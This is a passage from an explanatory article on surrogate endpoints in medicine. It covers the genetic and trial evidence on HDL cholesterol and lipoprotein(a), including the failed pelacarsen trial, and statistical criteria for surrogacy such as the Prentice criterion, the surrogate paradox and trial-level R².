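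The gene SCARB1 shows how HDL cholesterol can be high even when HDL's function is impaired. It makes the receptor through which the liver takes cholesterol out of HDL particles. Zanoni and colleagues reported in 2016 that people with a rare variant that disables the receptor had unusually high HDL cholesterol and about 1.8 times the odds of coronary disease. Their HDL cholesterol was presumably high because the liver could not remove it, so a reading that doctors would have welcomed was a sign that the process they cared about was failing. The increase in disease is uncertain because so few people carry the variant. Helgadottir and colleagues (2018) studied rare SCARB1 variants in Iceland and found higher HDL cholesterol but no increase in coronary disease. Neither study found that the extra HDL cholesterol protected against coronary disease.

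### Variants that imitate the drugs

Inheriting a less active form of CETP is like taking a very weak CETP inhibitor from birth. In the data from Voight and colleagues, a common variant of this kind raised HDL cholesterol by 3.9 mg/dL, lowered LDL cholesterol by 1.2 mg/dL and was associated with 4 per cent fewer heart attacks. They said it was difficult to tell whether the change in HDL or the change in LDL accounted for the lower risk.

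The size of the effect fits the fall in LDL cholesterol better than the rise in HDL cholesterol. If the cohort correlation were causal, the rise in HDL cholesterol should have reduced heart attacks by nearly 10 per cent, which is more than the confidence interval allows. Judging by the LDL score and a typical spread of LDL levels, the fall in LDL cholesterol should have reduced them by about 2 per cent, which is within the interval.

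Ference and colleagues (2017) studied more than 100,000 people and found that the benefit of CETP variants matched the fall in apolipoprotein B, and therefore in the number of LDL-type particles. In people who had also inherited variants that mimic the effect of a statin, the CETP variants still lowered LDL cholesterol by the full amount, but they lowered apolipoprotein B and cardiovascular risk by less. This fits the failure of evacetrapib, which most patients took with a statin.

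### What genes add to the drug trials

The drug trials and the genetic studies have different weaknesses. The drugs changed HDL cholesterol by a lot, but only for a few years and with side effects, and most of them acted on CETP. Inherited variants change it only slightly, but for life and through several different proteins. Torcetrapib's effect on aldosterone could have hidden a benefit in the ILLUMINATE trial, but it can't explain the genetic results, which come from people who never took the drug. If HDL cholesterol is protective, one hidden harm must have offset the benefit of raising it with dalcetrapib, and a different one must offset the benefit of LIPG variants that raise it.

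### Lipoprotein(a) and the pelacarsen trial

Genetic evidence counted against HDL as a target, though doctors had believed in it, but supported lipoprotein(a), an LDL-like particle with an extra protein. About one person in five has a high level of lipoprotein(a). Genes determine roughly 90 per cent of a person's level, according to DocCheck's *Lipoprotein(a)* (2026), so diet and exercise hardly change it. Voight and colleagues included a variant in LPA, the gene for the extra protein, and found that the version that raises lipoprotein(a) was associated with a 72 per cent higher risk of heart attack. Pleiotropy is a less obvious worry here than with most variants, because the gene makes part of the particle itself.

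Pelacarsen reduces the liver's production of lipoprotein(a). The Lp(a)HORIZON trial tested it in 8,350 people who had cardiovascular disease and a lipoprotein(a) level of at least 70 mg/dL. Over a median of 4.7 years, the level fell by 78.4 per cent on the drug and by 3.2 per cent on placebo. But 12.3 per cent of the pelacarsen group had a major cardiovascular event, compared with 12.1 per cent of the placebo group. The hazard ratio was 1.02, and its p-value of 0.76 implies a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.90 to 1.16.

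Novartis has abandoned the drug. Steven Nissen, who presented the results, told CNN that "it wasn't a near miss" and that everyone had expected the drug to work, according to CP24's *A promising drug for an inherited heart risk flops, stunning doctors* (2026). But in an editorial described in the American College of Cardiology's *ALPACA* (2025), Daniel Rader, a co-author of the 2012 HDL study, had called the value of lowering lipoprotein(a) one of the biggest questions in cardiovascular medicine.

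The trial was just large enough to test the genetic prediction. Burgess and colleagues estimated in 2018 that a drug would have to lower lipoprotein(a) by about 100 mg/dL to prevent as many events as lowering LDL cholesterol by 38 mg/dL, which prevents about 22 per cent. In patients who entered the trial at 70 mg/dL, the drug would have lowered lipoprotein(a) by about 53 mg/dL compared with placebo, and by more in those who started higher. That implies at least 12 per cent fewer events, which is slightly more than any reduction within the confidence interval.

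Cardiologists disagree about the reason. Gebauer, Kronenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Risikofaktor Lipoprotein(a)*, discuss several possibilities:

- Treatment came too late. The patients had lived with high lipoprotein(a) since birth, and less than five years of treatment may not undo the damage. But treatment with statins also starts late, and it works. The estimate from Burgess and colleagues already allows for a short trial by assuming that lipoprotein(a) behaves like LDL cholesterol, so this explanation requires damage that is harder to reverse than LDL's.
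- The patients were already well treated. Their LDL cholesterol averaged 65 mg/dL, and 95 per cent took statins. Lipoprotein(a) may matter less in such people, although about one in eight of them still had an event.
- Too many patients stopped. About 21 per cent of the pelacarsen group gave up the drug early, many because of reactions to it. But those who stayed on it throughout did no better than the placebo group, and neither did those whose lipoprotein(a) fell furthest. Such comparisons are open to the same bias as comparisons of responders in CAST, though here the bias would probably have favoured the drug.
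- Lipoprotein(a) is not a cause of heart attacks after all. In that case the genetic studies were wrong, and nobody has yet explained how.

Another possibility is that a harmful side effect of pelacarsen cancelled a real benefit. Supporters of HDL-raising drugs made the same argument after torcetrapib failed. A trial of another drug with the same target as pelacarsen could test this explanation.

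Schwitzer (2026), in *What we can learn from “slam dunk” trials that failed*, quotes a STAT report that genetics was supposed to improve the odds of success in heart disease but had not. That is true of this trial but too pessimistic as a general rule. Minikel and colleagues (2024) estimated that drugs with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to succeed in clinical development as drugs without it. Most drugs fail, so a target can have much better odds than average and still be risky.

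Genetic evidence may also be better at ruling targets out than at ruling them in. If people with a lifelong difference in a marker have the same risk of disease as everyone else, changing the marker for a few years in old age is unlikely to help, unless the variant also does some harm that masks a benefit. If a lifelong difference does affect risk, a drug may still be given too late to help. The HDL study found no difference in risk, and the CETP trials that finished after it gave little reason to doubt that result. The lipoprotein(a) studies found that lifelong differences do affect risk.

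Trials of two more drugs, olpasiran and lepodisiran, should help distinguish between the explanations for pelacarsen's failure. Both drugs lower lipoprotein(a) by more than 90 per cent. The lepodisiran outcome trial has about 17,300 participants, according to ConsultantLive, and DocCheck expects the first results in about two years, including evidence on people who do not yet have cardiovascular disease. If those people benefit, the patients who took pelacarsen probably started it too late. If they don't, it will be much harder to argue that lipoprotein(a) is a useful target.

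## Formal conditions for a marker to stand in for survival

A marker can mislead drug developers even when correlation, genetics and a plausible mechanism all support it, as happened with lipoprotein(a). Since 1989, statisticians have tried to work out what else must hold before an effect on a marker can stand in for an effect on survival, and they have found several sets of sufficient conditions. But researchers can usually check these conditions only in a trial that also measures survival, which is the trial the marker was supposed to replace.

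In the usual notation, T is the treatment (1 for patients on the drug, 0 for patients on placebo), S is the marker and Y is the true outcome. In this section, higher values of S and Y are better. An arrow, as in T → S, means that changing T changes S.

### The Prentice criterion

Under the strict definition in Prentice (1989), *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, a marker S is a surrogate for an outcome Y if a test of whether the drug affects S is also a valid test of whether the drug affects Y. A single trial cannot confirm this, because it gives only one answer for S and one for Y. Prentice therefore added a working criterion that once S is known, knowing the treatment T must not improve the prediction of Y, or P(Y | S, T) = P(Y | S).

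For HDL cholesterol, this would mean that patients with a reading of 60 mg/dL survive equally often whether a drug raised their HDL to that level or it was there naturally. If the patients on the drug die more often, the same reading predicts a different risk of death in each group.

The criterion is hard to verify because it requires the absence of any leftover effect of treatment. A trial can show that a leftover effect exists, but failing to find one may only mean that the trial was too small. Chen (2026), in *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?*, measured how serious this problem is in online experiments, where companies want to predict a slow result, such as a purchase, from a fast one, such as a website visit. One method is to analyse the predictions as if they were real results, which is valid if a version of Prentice's criterion holds. In a marketing experiment with 64,000 customers,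 the method's estimate was off by about 25 per cent, and its 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the right answer only 7 per cent of the time. A statistical check for the problem detected it in just 11 per cent of the runs. The check did detect the same kind of problem in an experiment with 14 million users, which is far larger than any drug trial.

Even when the Prentice criterion holds exactly, a drug can improve the marker without improving survival. Suppose that, with or without the drug, 80 per cent of patients with low readings survive, 90 per cent with middle readings and 80 per cent with high readings. On placebo, half the patients have low readings and half have middle readings. The drug moves everyone up one level, so half have middle readings and half high. Survival is 85 per cent in both groups. *Does the Prentice criterion validate surrogate endpoints?* makes the general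 point that, contrary to popular belief, the criterion does not let researchers infer an effect on the true outcome from an effect on the surrogate. The example is realistic, since people with very high HDL cholesterol die more often than people nearer the middle.

### What an unmeasured cause does to the criterion

The criterion can also give the wrong answer when an unmeasured variable U, such as the extent of scarring in the heart, affects both the marker and the outcome. Chen gives a simple case in which S = T + U and Y = S + U. The drug raises Y by 1 entirely by raising S by 1, which makes S a nearly ideal surrogate.

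Suppose a patient on placebo and a patient on the drug both have S = 5. The placebo patient must have U = 5, so Y = 10. The treated patient must have U = 4, so Y = 9. At the same value of S, treated patients do worse, so the criterion fails. An analyst would wrongly suspect that the drug has a hidden harm.

A small change to the equations produces the opposite mistake. Let S = T + U as before, but let Y = T + U, so that the marker has no effect on the outcome and the drug improves it by another route. Y equals S in every patient, so the criterion holds perfectly. But a second drug that only raised S would not help anyone, even though the marker had passed Prentice's test in the first drug's trial.

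Analysts often report the share of a drug's effect that disappears when they adjust for the marker, but this share is unreliable for the same reason. In Chen's case, the drug's effect is +1 before adjustment and −1 after it, so the share is 200 per cent. In the altered case, the share is 100 per cent, although the marker has no effect. *Bayesian meta-analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* points out that holding the marker constant in an analysis is not equivalent to controlling it in an experiment.

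### Where the causal arrows can go

In 1996, Thomas Fleming and David DeMets drew four causal diagrams that explain how a surrogate can fail. The National Academies' *Perspectives on Biomarker and Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation* (2011) reprints them.

- The marker is off the causal path. The disease changes S and also changes Y, but no arrow runs from S to Y. The CD4 count of pregnant women with HIV is an example.
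- The disease affects Y by several paths, and the drug blocks only the one that runs through S. The benefit may be real, but a doctor who looks only at the marker will expect too much.
- The drug works along a path that misses S, or S hardly responds to it. Judging by the marker then means rejecting a useful drug, which is roughly what the Nottingham researchers did when they lost interest in beta-blockers.
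- The drug affects Y in ways that have nothing to do with the disease. The blood clots in the hematocrit trial are a likely example.

One drug can fit more than one of these layouts. All four also leave out differences between patients. When patients differ, a drug can do harm even if it affects Y only through S and a higher S is good for patients on average.

### Three ways to improve a marker without helping patients

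Invented numbers can illustrate these failures, beginning with a marker that is off the causal path. Half of a group of patients have healthy hearts, a marker reading of 60 and a 95 per cent chance of surviving the year. The other half have damaged hearts, a reading of 40 and an 85 per cent chance. A reading 20 units higher therefore goes with ten more survivors per hundred patients.

A drug raises every reading by 20 units without changing the heart. The patients with damaged hearts now have readings of 60, but 85 per cent of them survive, as before, and overall survival is still 90 per cent. The drug would look like a success in a trial that measured only the marker. If the trial also counted deaths, an analyst could see the problem by comparing patients with a reading of 60, of whom 95 per cent survive on placebo and 85 per cent on the drug.

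Next, suppose that raising the marker S prolongs life, but the drug also does harm by another route. Let Y be months of life. The drug raises S by 2 units, and each unit adds 0.5 months, a gain of one month. The drug also directly shortens life by 1.5 months, for a net loss of 0.5 months. Within each group, patients with higher readings still live longer, so the correlation does not reveal the harm. A version of the drug that raised S by more than 3 units would help if the harm stayed at 1.5 months. If the harm grew in proportion to the effect on S, no dose would help.

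In the most surprising case, the drug does no harm except through the marker. Everyone starts with S = 0. The drug raises S to 1 in 60 per cent of patients, which lowers their chance of survival by 10 percentage points. It leaves S at 0 in the other 40 per cent, although raising S would have increased their chance of survival by 30 points. The survival figures below are consistent with these effects.

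| | 60% of patients | 40% of patients | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival if S = 0 | 80% | 50% | 68% |
| Survival if S = 1 | 70% | 80% | 74% |
| Marker on the drug | 1 | 0 | 0.6 on average |
| Survival on the drug | 70% | 50% | 62% |

Raising the marker S in everyone would increase average survival by 6 points (0.4 × 30 − 0.6 × 10). The drug lowers average survival by 6 points (0.6 × 10) because it raises S only in the patients whom the increase harms.

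In this example, the drug lowers the responders' chance of survival, but they were so much healthier to begin with that they still do better than the non-responders. Among treated patients, 70 per cent of those whose marker improved survived, compared with 50 per cent of those whose marker did not. These figures would reassure a doctor who followed the treated patients. A similar comparison of responders and non-responders misled cardiologists before CAST.

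### The surrogate paradox

*Criteria for surrogate end points*, a 2007 paper by Chen, Geng and Jia, named this kind of failure the surrogate paradox. A treatment improves the marker and a better marker improves the outcome on average, yet the treatment worsens the outcome. The drug with the direct harm of 1.5 months also fits this definition. The drug that raised readings in patients with damaged hearts does not, because its marker had no effect on survival and the drug caused no deaths.

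Some statisticians use the term more loosely, for any marker that merely correlates with the outcome. Hsiao and Parast (2026), in *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience*, call the antiarrhythmic drugs the most famous case. Under the strict definition, calling them a case would require evidence that having fewer extra beats helps heart attack survivors on average, and CAST could not provide it.

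Chen, Geng and Jia illustrated the surrogate paradox with invented numbers for an antiarrhythmic drug, which Yin, Liu and colleagues (2016) reproduce in *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities*. The marker is either good or poor. In 30 per cent of patients, survival depends on the marker, and 98 per cent survive with a good one and none with a poor one. The other 70 per cent nearly all survive either way. The drug increases the share of all patients with a good marker from 31 to 93 per cent, but reduces it from 98 to 79 per cent among those whose survival depends on it. Survival across all patients falls from 97.4 to 92.5 per cent.

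In this example, a good marker is better than a poor one for every kind of patient, so the harm comes entirely from a minority in whom the drug makes the marker worse. Trialists who looked only at the average change in the marker would miss this harm. Multiplying the drug's average effect on the marker (62.2 points) by the marker's average effect on survival (30.1 points) predicts a gain of almost 19 points, which would put survival above 100 per cent. Yin and colleagues show that this multiplication is correct if the drug acts only through the marker and no unmeasured cause affects both marker and outcome.

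### Conditions that rule the paradox out

The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele turned the possible causes of the paradox into three questions, which *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* sets out:

1. Might the treatment harm patients by a route that does not pass through the marker?
2. Might the link between marker and outcome be due to confounding?
3. Might the treatment change the marker in different people from those in whom the marker affects the outcome?

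If the answer to all three questions is "probably not", doctors can rely on the marker more confidently. Answering them takes judgement, though, and researchers cannot answer any of them with a trial that measures only the marker. Before 1989, many cardiologists would probably have answered "probably not" to the first question for flecainide.

*On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (Ma, Yin and colleagues, 2017) describes conditions proposed by Wu and colleagues that researchers can test with data. In at least one of the drug and placebo groups, the average outcome must never get worse as the marker reading rises. At every reading, the average outcome must also be at least as good in the drug group as in the placebo group. If both conditions hold, and at least as many patients on the drug as on placebo exceed any given marker threshold, the drug cannot worsen the average outcome.

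Suppose that outcomes in the placebo group never worsen as readings rise. Giving those patients the higher readings of the treated group would then not lower their average outcome. If treated patients also do at least as well as placebo patients at each of those readings, the treated group's average outcome is at least as high as the placebo group's. In the 60–40 example the last condition fails, because patients with S = 0 survive 50 per cent of the time on the drug and 68 per cent on placebo.

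Hsiao, Tian and Parast (2025), in *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox*, point out that researchers can test such conditions only in a study that has measured the true outcome, where they can already see whether the drug helped. To use the result in a later study that measures only the marker, they must assume that the relationship between marker and outcome has not changed. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a marker that fails them may still correctly indicate whether a drug helps.

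Chen, Geng and Jia proposed conditions for a "consistent surrogate", a marker for which the direction of a treatment's effect on survival follows from the treatment's effect on the marker and the marker's effect on survival. According to Yin and colleagues, nobody can check these conditions because they involve the unmeasured causes.

### A test for trials that measure only the marker

Yin and colleagues looked for a test that works when a new trial has no survival data. They assume that the marker and outcome are each either good or poor and that the drug acts only through the marker. Researchers then need marker and outcome data from an earlier group of patients on the comparison treatment, marker data from the new trial, and an estimate from elsewhere of how much a good marker improves survival on average (γ).

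The drug must improve survival if γ is larger than the sum of two shares:

γ > P(S = poor | drug) + P(S = good and Y = good | comparison)

The formula assumes the worst about everything researchers cannot observe. Giving every patient a good marker would produce γ more survivors than giving every patient a poor one. The drug leaves some patients with a poor marker, and at worst all of them die when a good marker would have saved them. Some people in the comparison group have a good marker and survive, and at worst all of them survive only because of it. If γ exceeds the sum of these two worst-case amounts, the drug still improves survival. Yin and colleagues also derive a second threshold from the earlier group alone, and γ needs to exceed only the lower threshold.

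In the invented antiarrhythmic example, 7.0 per cent of treated patients have a poor marker, and 30.2 per cent of the comparison group have a good marker and survive. These proportions add up to the threshold of 0.372. Because γ is only 0.301, researchers could not have ruled out the paradox from the marker data.

A drug that fails the test is not necessarily harmful. Yin and colleagues construct two hypothetical populations that yield identical data on everything researchers could measure, yet the drug raises the share of good outcomes by 14 percentage points in one and lowers it by 10 in the other. They prove that whenever γ is below the threshold, the data are consistent with some population in which the drug does harm. No analysis of the same data can therefore rule out harm without further assumptions.

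Yin and colleagues use blood pressure, the standard case of a successful surrogate, as their real example. The ACCORD trial compared two blood pressure targets in 4,733 people with type 2 diabetes. After a year, systolic pressure averaged 119.3 mm Hg in the group with the stricter target and 133.5 in the other. Yin and colleagues combined these readings with ten-year survival from an earlier British study and a rough assumption about how much normal blood pressure improves survival. Given these inputs, the stricter target could have done anything from lowering ten-year survival by 33 percentage points to raising it by 16.5. To rule out harm, normal blood pressure would have had to improve survival by 69 points, but they had assumed 1.35.

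If the drugs could also act by other routes, their possible effect on survival ranged from a loss of 83.5 percentage points to a gain of 16.5. About 83.5 per cent of the comparison patients survived, so this is the full range, from every survivor dying to everyone being saved, and the marker did not narrow it.

Few markers for a disease that most patients survive will pass a test that blood pressure fails so badly. The test seems more useful as a measure of how much doctors rely on other evidence. They trust blood pressure because many trials of different drugs have counted strokes and heart attacks. The next section covers trial-level association, which is an attempt to quantify that kind of evidence.

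### Sorting patients by how their marker would respond

Principal stratification, which Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin introduced in 2002, groups patients by the marker readings they would have with and without the drug. *Informed decision-making* describes one of its requirements, causal necessity, under which the drug can affect the outcome only if it affects the marker. The drug should therefore make no difference to survival among patients whose marker would be the same either way. Checking this would expose many off-target effects, but nobody can observe both readings for the same patient, so researchers need further assumptions to work out who belongs in which group. Causal necessity is also not sufficient. In the 60–40 example, the 40 per cent whose marker does not change have the same survival on the drug and on placebo, but the drug still lowers survival overall.

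A drug can also improve the average outcome while harming many patients. Ma and colleagues construct a case in which the drug worsens nobody's marker, improving the marker harms nobody, and Prentice's criterion holds exactly. The drug causes a good outcome in 26.5 per cent of patients and a bad one in 23.5 per cent, so the average improves by 3 percentage points. Ma and colleagues call this the individual surrogate paradox. They mention warfarin as a real case where it could occur, because the drug prevents strokes in people with atrial fibrillation but causes dangerous bleeding in some of them.

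Only one of the existing criteria examined ensures, without further assumptions, that a marker cannot hide harm to individuals. It requires that the marker have just two levels and that the drug affect survival only through that marker. With three levels, a marker can hide such harm even when the drug's whole effect passes through it.

### Carrying a marker over to a new trial

Most of these conditions describe a finished study, whereas a drug company wants to know about the next one. A new trial may use a different dose, enrol sicker patients or test a different drug, and any of these can change what a marker reading implies about survival.

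Hsiao and colleagues ask how large such a change would have to be for a drug that improves the marker to do harm. They start with the relationship between marker and outcome in an old study, separately for treated and untreated patients. They then generate many altered versions of those relationships by computer, some close to the original and some further away. They apply each version to the marker readings from the new study to calculate the drug's effect on the outcome. The share of versions in which the drug does harm is called the "resilience probability", a confusing name because a higher value is worse.

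A marker is a risky guide if slight alterations can turn a benefit into a harm. But with only one old study, the researchers have to choose how large the alterations can be, and whether the marker counts as risky depends on that choice.

Hsiao and Parast reduce this problem by using several completed studies. They estimate how much the relationship between marker and outcome varies from study to study, then simulate new versions of that relationship with about the same amount of variation. They applied the method to schizophrenia trials.

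The method's weak point is its assumption that the next study will differ from the old ones only as much as they differed from each other. That may be reasonable for another trial of the same drug, but it is much less so for a new compound. If a company had used the method on several statin trials before it tested torcetrapib, it could not have learned from their data that torcetrapib raises aldosterone.

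A patient's benefit from a drug is the difference between the outcome on it and the outcome without it, but researchers only ever see one of the two. Many methods therefore make an assumption about how the two outcomes are related. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers*, more cautiously consider a range of possible relationships and look for the rescaled version of the marker that best predicts patients' benefit in the worst case. A prediction that ignores the marker scores zero. If the data are compatible with the marker and outcome moving in opposite directions, the method shrinks the marker's weight towards zero.

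Their method can also adjust for a new population, such as one with more elderly patients. It needs only the new patients' characteristics at the start, but it assumes that people with the same characteristics would respond in the same way in both populations. They test whether the change in kidney function after 18 months can stand in for the change after two years, which is a fairly easy case because both use the same measurement, taken six months apart.

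### Markers that a computer assembles

Researchers increasingly combine many measurements into one score and let an algorithm choose the weights. The obvious method is to pick the weights that best predict the outcome. Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues (2026) explain why this can fail in *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments*. If a common cause affects both the measurements and the outcome, the algorithm will give weight to measurements that predict the outcome without influencing it. More data will not correct this, because the correlation is real.

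Another approach is to choose a score that a drug changes, on average, by the same amount as it changes the outcome. Margueritte and colleagues show that this condition is far too easy to meet. Suppose that a drug increases survival by 2 points and also raises an irrelevant blood marker by 10 units. Multiplying the marker by 0.2 gives a score with exactly the right average effect. Any single measurement that the drug changes can be rescaled to meet this condition.

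They therefore require the score to match the drug's effect in different kinds of patients as well as on average. If the drug helps older patients but not younger ones, the score should show the same pattern. An irrelevant marker is less likely to pass that test by chance. In their experiments, one of their two algorithms for this produced scores that predicted the true effect better than established methods did.

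The approach still assumes that Prentice's criterion holds for the measurements taken together with the patients' characteristics, and that the relationships carry over to the new trial. Using many measurements makes the criterion more plausible, because a harm that doesn't show up in one marker may show up in another. Margueritte and colleagues identify two situations that remain difficult. In one, the drug affects the outcome directly. In the other, the process that matters is unmeasured and the available markers are only rough indicators of it, as HDL cholesterol may be for the removal of cholesterol from arteries.

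With thousands of candidate markers, some will look like good surrogates by chance. Hughes, Thiébaut and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers*, address this by requiring consistency across trials. For each marker, they calculate the probability that a random treated person has a higher reading than a random untreated one, and compare it with the same probability for the outcome. They pool the difference across trials, keep the markers for which it is reliably small, and combine those into a weighted score. They advise testing the score on data not used to build it.

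The method was used to find patterns of gene activity that could stand in for the antibody response to flu vaccines. The antibody response is itself a marker, since the purpose of the vaccine is to prevent illness. A score that predicted the antibody response perfectly would therefore predict protection only as well as antibodies do.

Chen recommends measuring the true outcome in a random part of the sample and using it to correct the marker-based predictions for everyone. Suppose that in a random fifth of the participants the treatment improved the outcome by 2.0 points, while the predictions for the same people implied 3.0. For the whole sample, the predictions imply 3.4. The simplest correction adds the difference between the two predictions, 0.4, to the measured effect, giving 2.4. The predictions exaggerate the effect in both the fifth and the whole sample, so subtracting one from the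 other cancels most of the exaggeration. In practice the method, called PPI++, also adjusts the weight given to the predictions, and if they are poor it relies mainly on the measured outcomes.

This correction works without Prentice's criterion, but only if the fifth is chosen at random and contains enough events. In a sample of 30,000 users who rarely bought anything, Chen found that the correction's 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true value only 85 per cent of the time. Deaths are similarly rare in many drug trials, where researchers would learn little about survival from a random fifth of the patients.

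## How well marker effects predict survival effects across many trials

Statisticians can use the results of many trials to measure how closely drugs' effects on a marker predict their effects on the true outcome. Most surrogates that researchers have checked this way predict poorly, and many have never been checked. Even a surrogate that has predicted well may not do so for a drug that works in a new way.

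### One pair of numbers from each trial

*The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments* (Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues, 2000) proposed a method that reduces each trial to two numbers, the drug's effect on the marker and its effect on the true outcome. If the pairs from many trials lie close to a straight line, researchers can use the line to predict a new drug's effect on survival from its effect on the marker.

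Suppose that six large trials each test a different drug, with these invented results:

| Trial | Improvement in marker (units) | Extra survivors per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 |
| B | 4 | 2 |
| C | 6 | 6 |
| D | 8 | 10 |
| E | 10 | 9 |
| F | 12 | 12 |

The best-fitting line predicts one extra survivor for each unit of improvement in the marker. It misses the six results by 1, −2, 0, 2, −1 and 0, and the squares of these errors add up to 10. Guessing the average benefit, 7 survivors, for every drug would give squared errors adding up to 80. The trial-level R² is therefore 1 − 10/80, or 0.875. A value of 1 means the marker effects predict the survival effects perfectly, and 0 means they predict no better than the average does.

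If the same six benefits had appeared in the order 9, 3, 12, 2, 6, 10, the R² would be 0.003. Every drug would still have improved both the marker and survival, but nobody could have used the marker to tell which drug saved the most lives.

Buyse and colleagues tried the method on four trials in advanced ovarian cancer, using the time until the cancer progressed as the surrogate for survival, and got an R² of 0.94. Four trials were too few for the analysis, so they treated most of the hospitals as if each had run its own trial, which gave 50 pairs. All 50 came from comparisons of the same two drug combinations, so the high R² is weak evidence about other treatments. In a trial for an eye disease, they tested whether a drug's effect on vision after six months predicted its effect after a year. The R² was only 0.69, which they considered too low, even though both measurements were of vision.

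A rough calculation of the same kind for the six HDL trials described earlier gives an R² of about 0.001 between the difference in HDL cholesterol between the two groups and the logarithm of the ratio for main events. Without torcetrapib, R² is still below 0.1. Six trials are very few, and the calculation ignores their different sizes, but the result fits the other evidence that a rise in HDL cholesterol does not predict benefit.

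R² will be low if the marker has no influence on the outcome, but also if it has an influence and the drugs have side effects of different sizes, so a low R² is not enough to tell why a marker fails. A high R² does not prove causation either. If every drug in a class changes the marker and separately prevents deaths, and stronger drugs do more of both, R² will be high even though the marker has no effect on survival.

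### The surrogate threshold effect

Burzykowski and Buyse (2006), in *Surrogate threshold effect*, proposed calculating the smallest effect on a marker that predicts a benefit on the true outcome, after allowing for the scatter between trials. A company with a new drug can use this threshold to judge how far the drug must move the marker to make a survival benefit very likely.

In the invented example, a drug that improves the marker by 3 units should produce 3 extra survivors per 1,000. But with only six trials and this much scatter, the 95 per cent prediction interval runs from about 2 extra deaths to 8 extra survivors. For a drug that improves the marker by 8 units, the interval runs from 3 to 13 extra survivors. The threshold is about 4.9 units, where the lower end of the interval crosses zero.

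Buyse, Burzykowski and colleagues (2008), in *Individual- and trial-level surrogacy in colorectal cancer*, calculated a threshold from ten trials of patients with early, operable cancer. The surrogate was disease-free survival, the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies. The threshold was a hazard ratio of 0.93, so a drug that reduced the hazard of recurrence or death by at least 7 per cent would probably also prolong life. Because a new trial's estimate is uncertain, its whole confidence interval should lie below 0.93.

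In advanced disease the surrogate was progression-free survival, the time until the cancer measurably worsens or the patient dies. Ten trials gave a threshold of 0.86, but it fell to 0.77 without one trial that had only 150 patients and very large benefits. A new drug with a hazard ratio of 0.80 for progression would therefore pass with that trial included and fail without it. Buyse and colleagues found no flaw that would justify removing the trial.

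### Why a marker can work among patients and fail among trials

Drugs given before breast cancer surgery sometimes leave no detectable cancer by the time of the operation, a result called a pathological complete response. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* describes an analysis of 12 trials with 11,955 patients. Patients with a complete response had 0.44 times the hazard of recurrence, progression or death as patients without one. But a drug's effect on the complete response rate did not reliably predict its effect on those events (trial-level R² 0.03, 95 per cent confidence interval 0 to 0.25).

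Differences between patients can explain much of this. People with less dangerous tumours may be more likely both to have a complete response and to stay well, whichever drug they take. Side effects also make the marker a worse predictor when their harm varies from drug to drug. A harm of the same size in every trial would lower the whole line without scattering the points.

Doctors can also weaken the relationship by acting on the marker. Suppose they give stronger treatment after surgery to patients without a complete response, and it helps those patients live as long as complete responders. Survival may then be the same with a drug that produced fewer complete responses as with the other drug, even if a complete response does prolong life.

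The trials may also have been too small. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the cancer returns within five years in 20 per cent of patients with a complete response and 40 per cent of the others. A drug that raises the complete response rate from 20 to 30 per cent would reduce recurrences only from 36 to 34 per cent, even if the link were entirely causal. A trial with 1,000 patients could not reliably detect that difference. The low R² is a good reason not to judge new drugs by complete response alone, but it doesn't show that the response is irrelevant.

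The same paper gives a more successful example from breast cancers with high levels of the growth-promoting protein HER2. Across eight trials with 21,480 patients, drug effects on disease-free survival predicted effects on overall survival with an R² of 0.85. It takes about six years for a fifth of these patients to have a recurrence or die, and about 13 years for a fifth to die, so using disease-free survival as the endpoint could halve the length of a trial.

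### How often surrogates pass

Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care, which assesses whether drugs benefit patients, has one of the few explicit standards for the correlation between effects on a marker and effects on survival. It requires the lower end of the correlation's confidence interval to be at least 0.85 (an R² of about 0.72).

Few cancer surrogates reach that level. Walia, Haslam and Prasad (2022), in *FDA validation of surrogate endpoints in oncology*, found 15 analyses by FDA staff. Only one reported a strong correlation with overall survival (0.93, for event-free survival in acute myeloid leukaemia). Five of the 15 compared only individual patients, so they could not show whether a drug's effect on the marker predicted its effect on survival. In six analyses that compared trials, the correlation between effects on progression-free survival and on overall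 survival ranged from 0.27 to 0.83. Thirteen of the 15 used only trials that companies had submitted to the FDA, which may be an unusually favourable sample.

In 2019, Haslam and colleagues reported that only 11 per cent of 78 validation studies in cancer found a high correlation between a surrogate endpoint and survival. Cooper, Tappenden and colleagues (2020), in *A systematic review of meta-analyses assessing the validity of tumour response endpoints*, reviewed 63 studies and found that tumour shrinkage was more weakly and less consistently linked to overall survival than to progression-free survival. In one FDA analysis in lung cancer, effects on shrinkage had a correlation of 0.94 with effects on progression, but only 0.30 with effects on survival.

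Outside cancer, the main problem is missing evidence. *Associations Between Surrogate Markers and Clinical Outcomes for Nononcologic Chronic Disease Treatments* (2024) examined 37 surrogates from the FDA's table and found no meta-analysis of trials for 22 of them. For the other 15, published meta-analyses reported a correlation or R² for 59 marker-outcome pairings, and it was high for only ten.

These surveys probably make some cancer surrogates look worse than they are. When patients on placebo get worse, doctors often switch them to the new drug or another effective one. This narrows the survival difference between the groups, even if the drug delayed the disease as the surrogate indicated. But a regulator with only the surrogate result still can't tell whether patients who get the drug early will live longer than those who get it late.

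### Cholesterol, HIV and myeloma

LDL cholesterol is one of the clearest successes among surrogate endpoints. In *Raising the bar for using surrogate endpoints in drug regulation*, Dawoud, Naci and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found a nearly linear relationship between how far LDL fell in each trial and how much the risk of heart attacks and other vascular events fell. This relationship is probably causal, as the genetic studies and drug trials described earlier suggest, and it holds for drugs that lower LDL in several ways.

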